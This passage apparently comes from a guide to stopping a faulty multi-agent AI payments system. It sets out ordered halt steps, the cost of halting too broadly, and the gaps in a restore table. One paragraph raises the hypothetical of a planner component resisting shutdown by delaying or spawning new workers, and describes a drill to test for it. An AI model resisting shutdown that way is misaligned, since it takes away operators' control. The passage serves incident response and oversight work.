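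A sensible halt might go as follows:

1. Cancel the system's access to the payments tool, and ask the payment provider to hold any payment that hasn't gone through.
2. Switch off the timer, and tell everyone who could restart the planner not to.
3. Stop the planner and then the workers, saving their contexts before the software deletes them.
4. Block this system's requests to the checking service, but leave the service running for the other company.
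5. Copy the memory store as evidence, and prevent any new run from reading it.

Access to money comes first because a payment may leave while the staff are still looking for the timer.

Stopping too much can also do harm. If the company shut down every system that used the same model and this delayed 40 invoices by three days, late fees of $100 per invoice per day would total $12,000, more than the original loss. If the company persuaded the checker's provider to switch off the whole service, another company's payments would go out unchecked or not at all. An emergency may justify such a broad halt when nobody knows where the fault is, but the staff should narrow the halt once they find out.

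The staff can't find the fault from the table of what restores what. It shows that they can restore the memory store from a backup, but not that the backup contains the same false record. The mistake spreads when components read that record, and the table doesn't show which ones do. For that, the company needs a second list of what each component reads and writes. The timer wasn't one of the nine components, so it wasn't in the original table, and someone has to look for anything else that can start a run.

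The table also does not show whether a component would try to prevent a shutdown. The company has to test that separately, by ordering a shutdown during a practice run and checking whether the planner obeys, delays or starts new workers.

Before switching the system back on, the staff should correct the record and run the pipeline with a test account for at least two days in a row. If the false bank details came from an old invoice that the workers will read again, the first day's payments could be correct and the record wrong again by the second morning.
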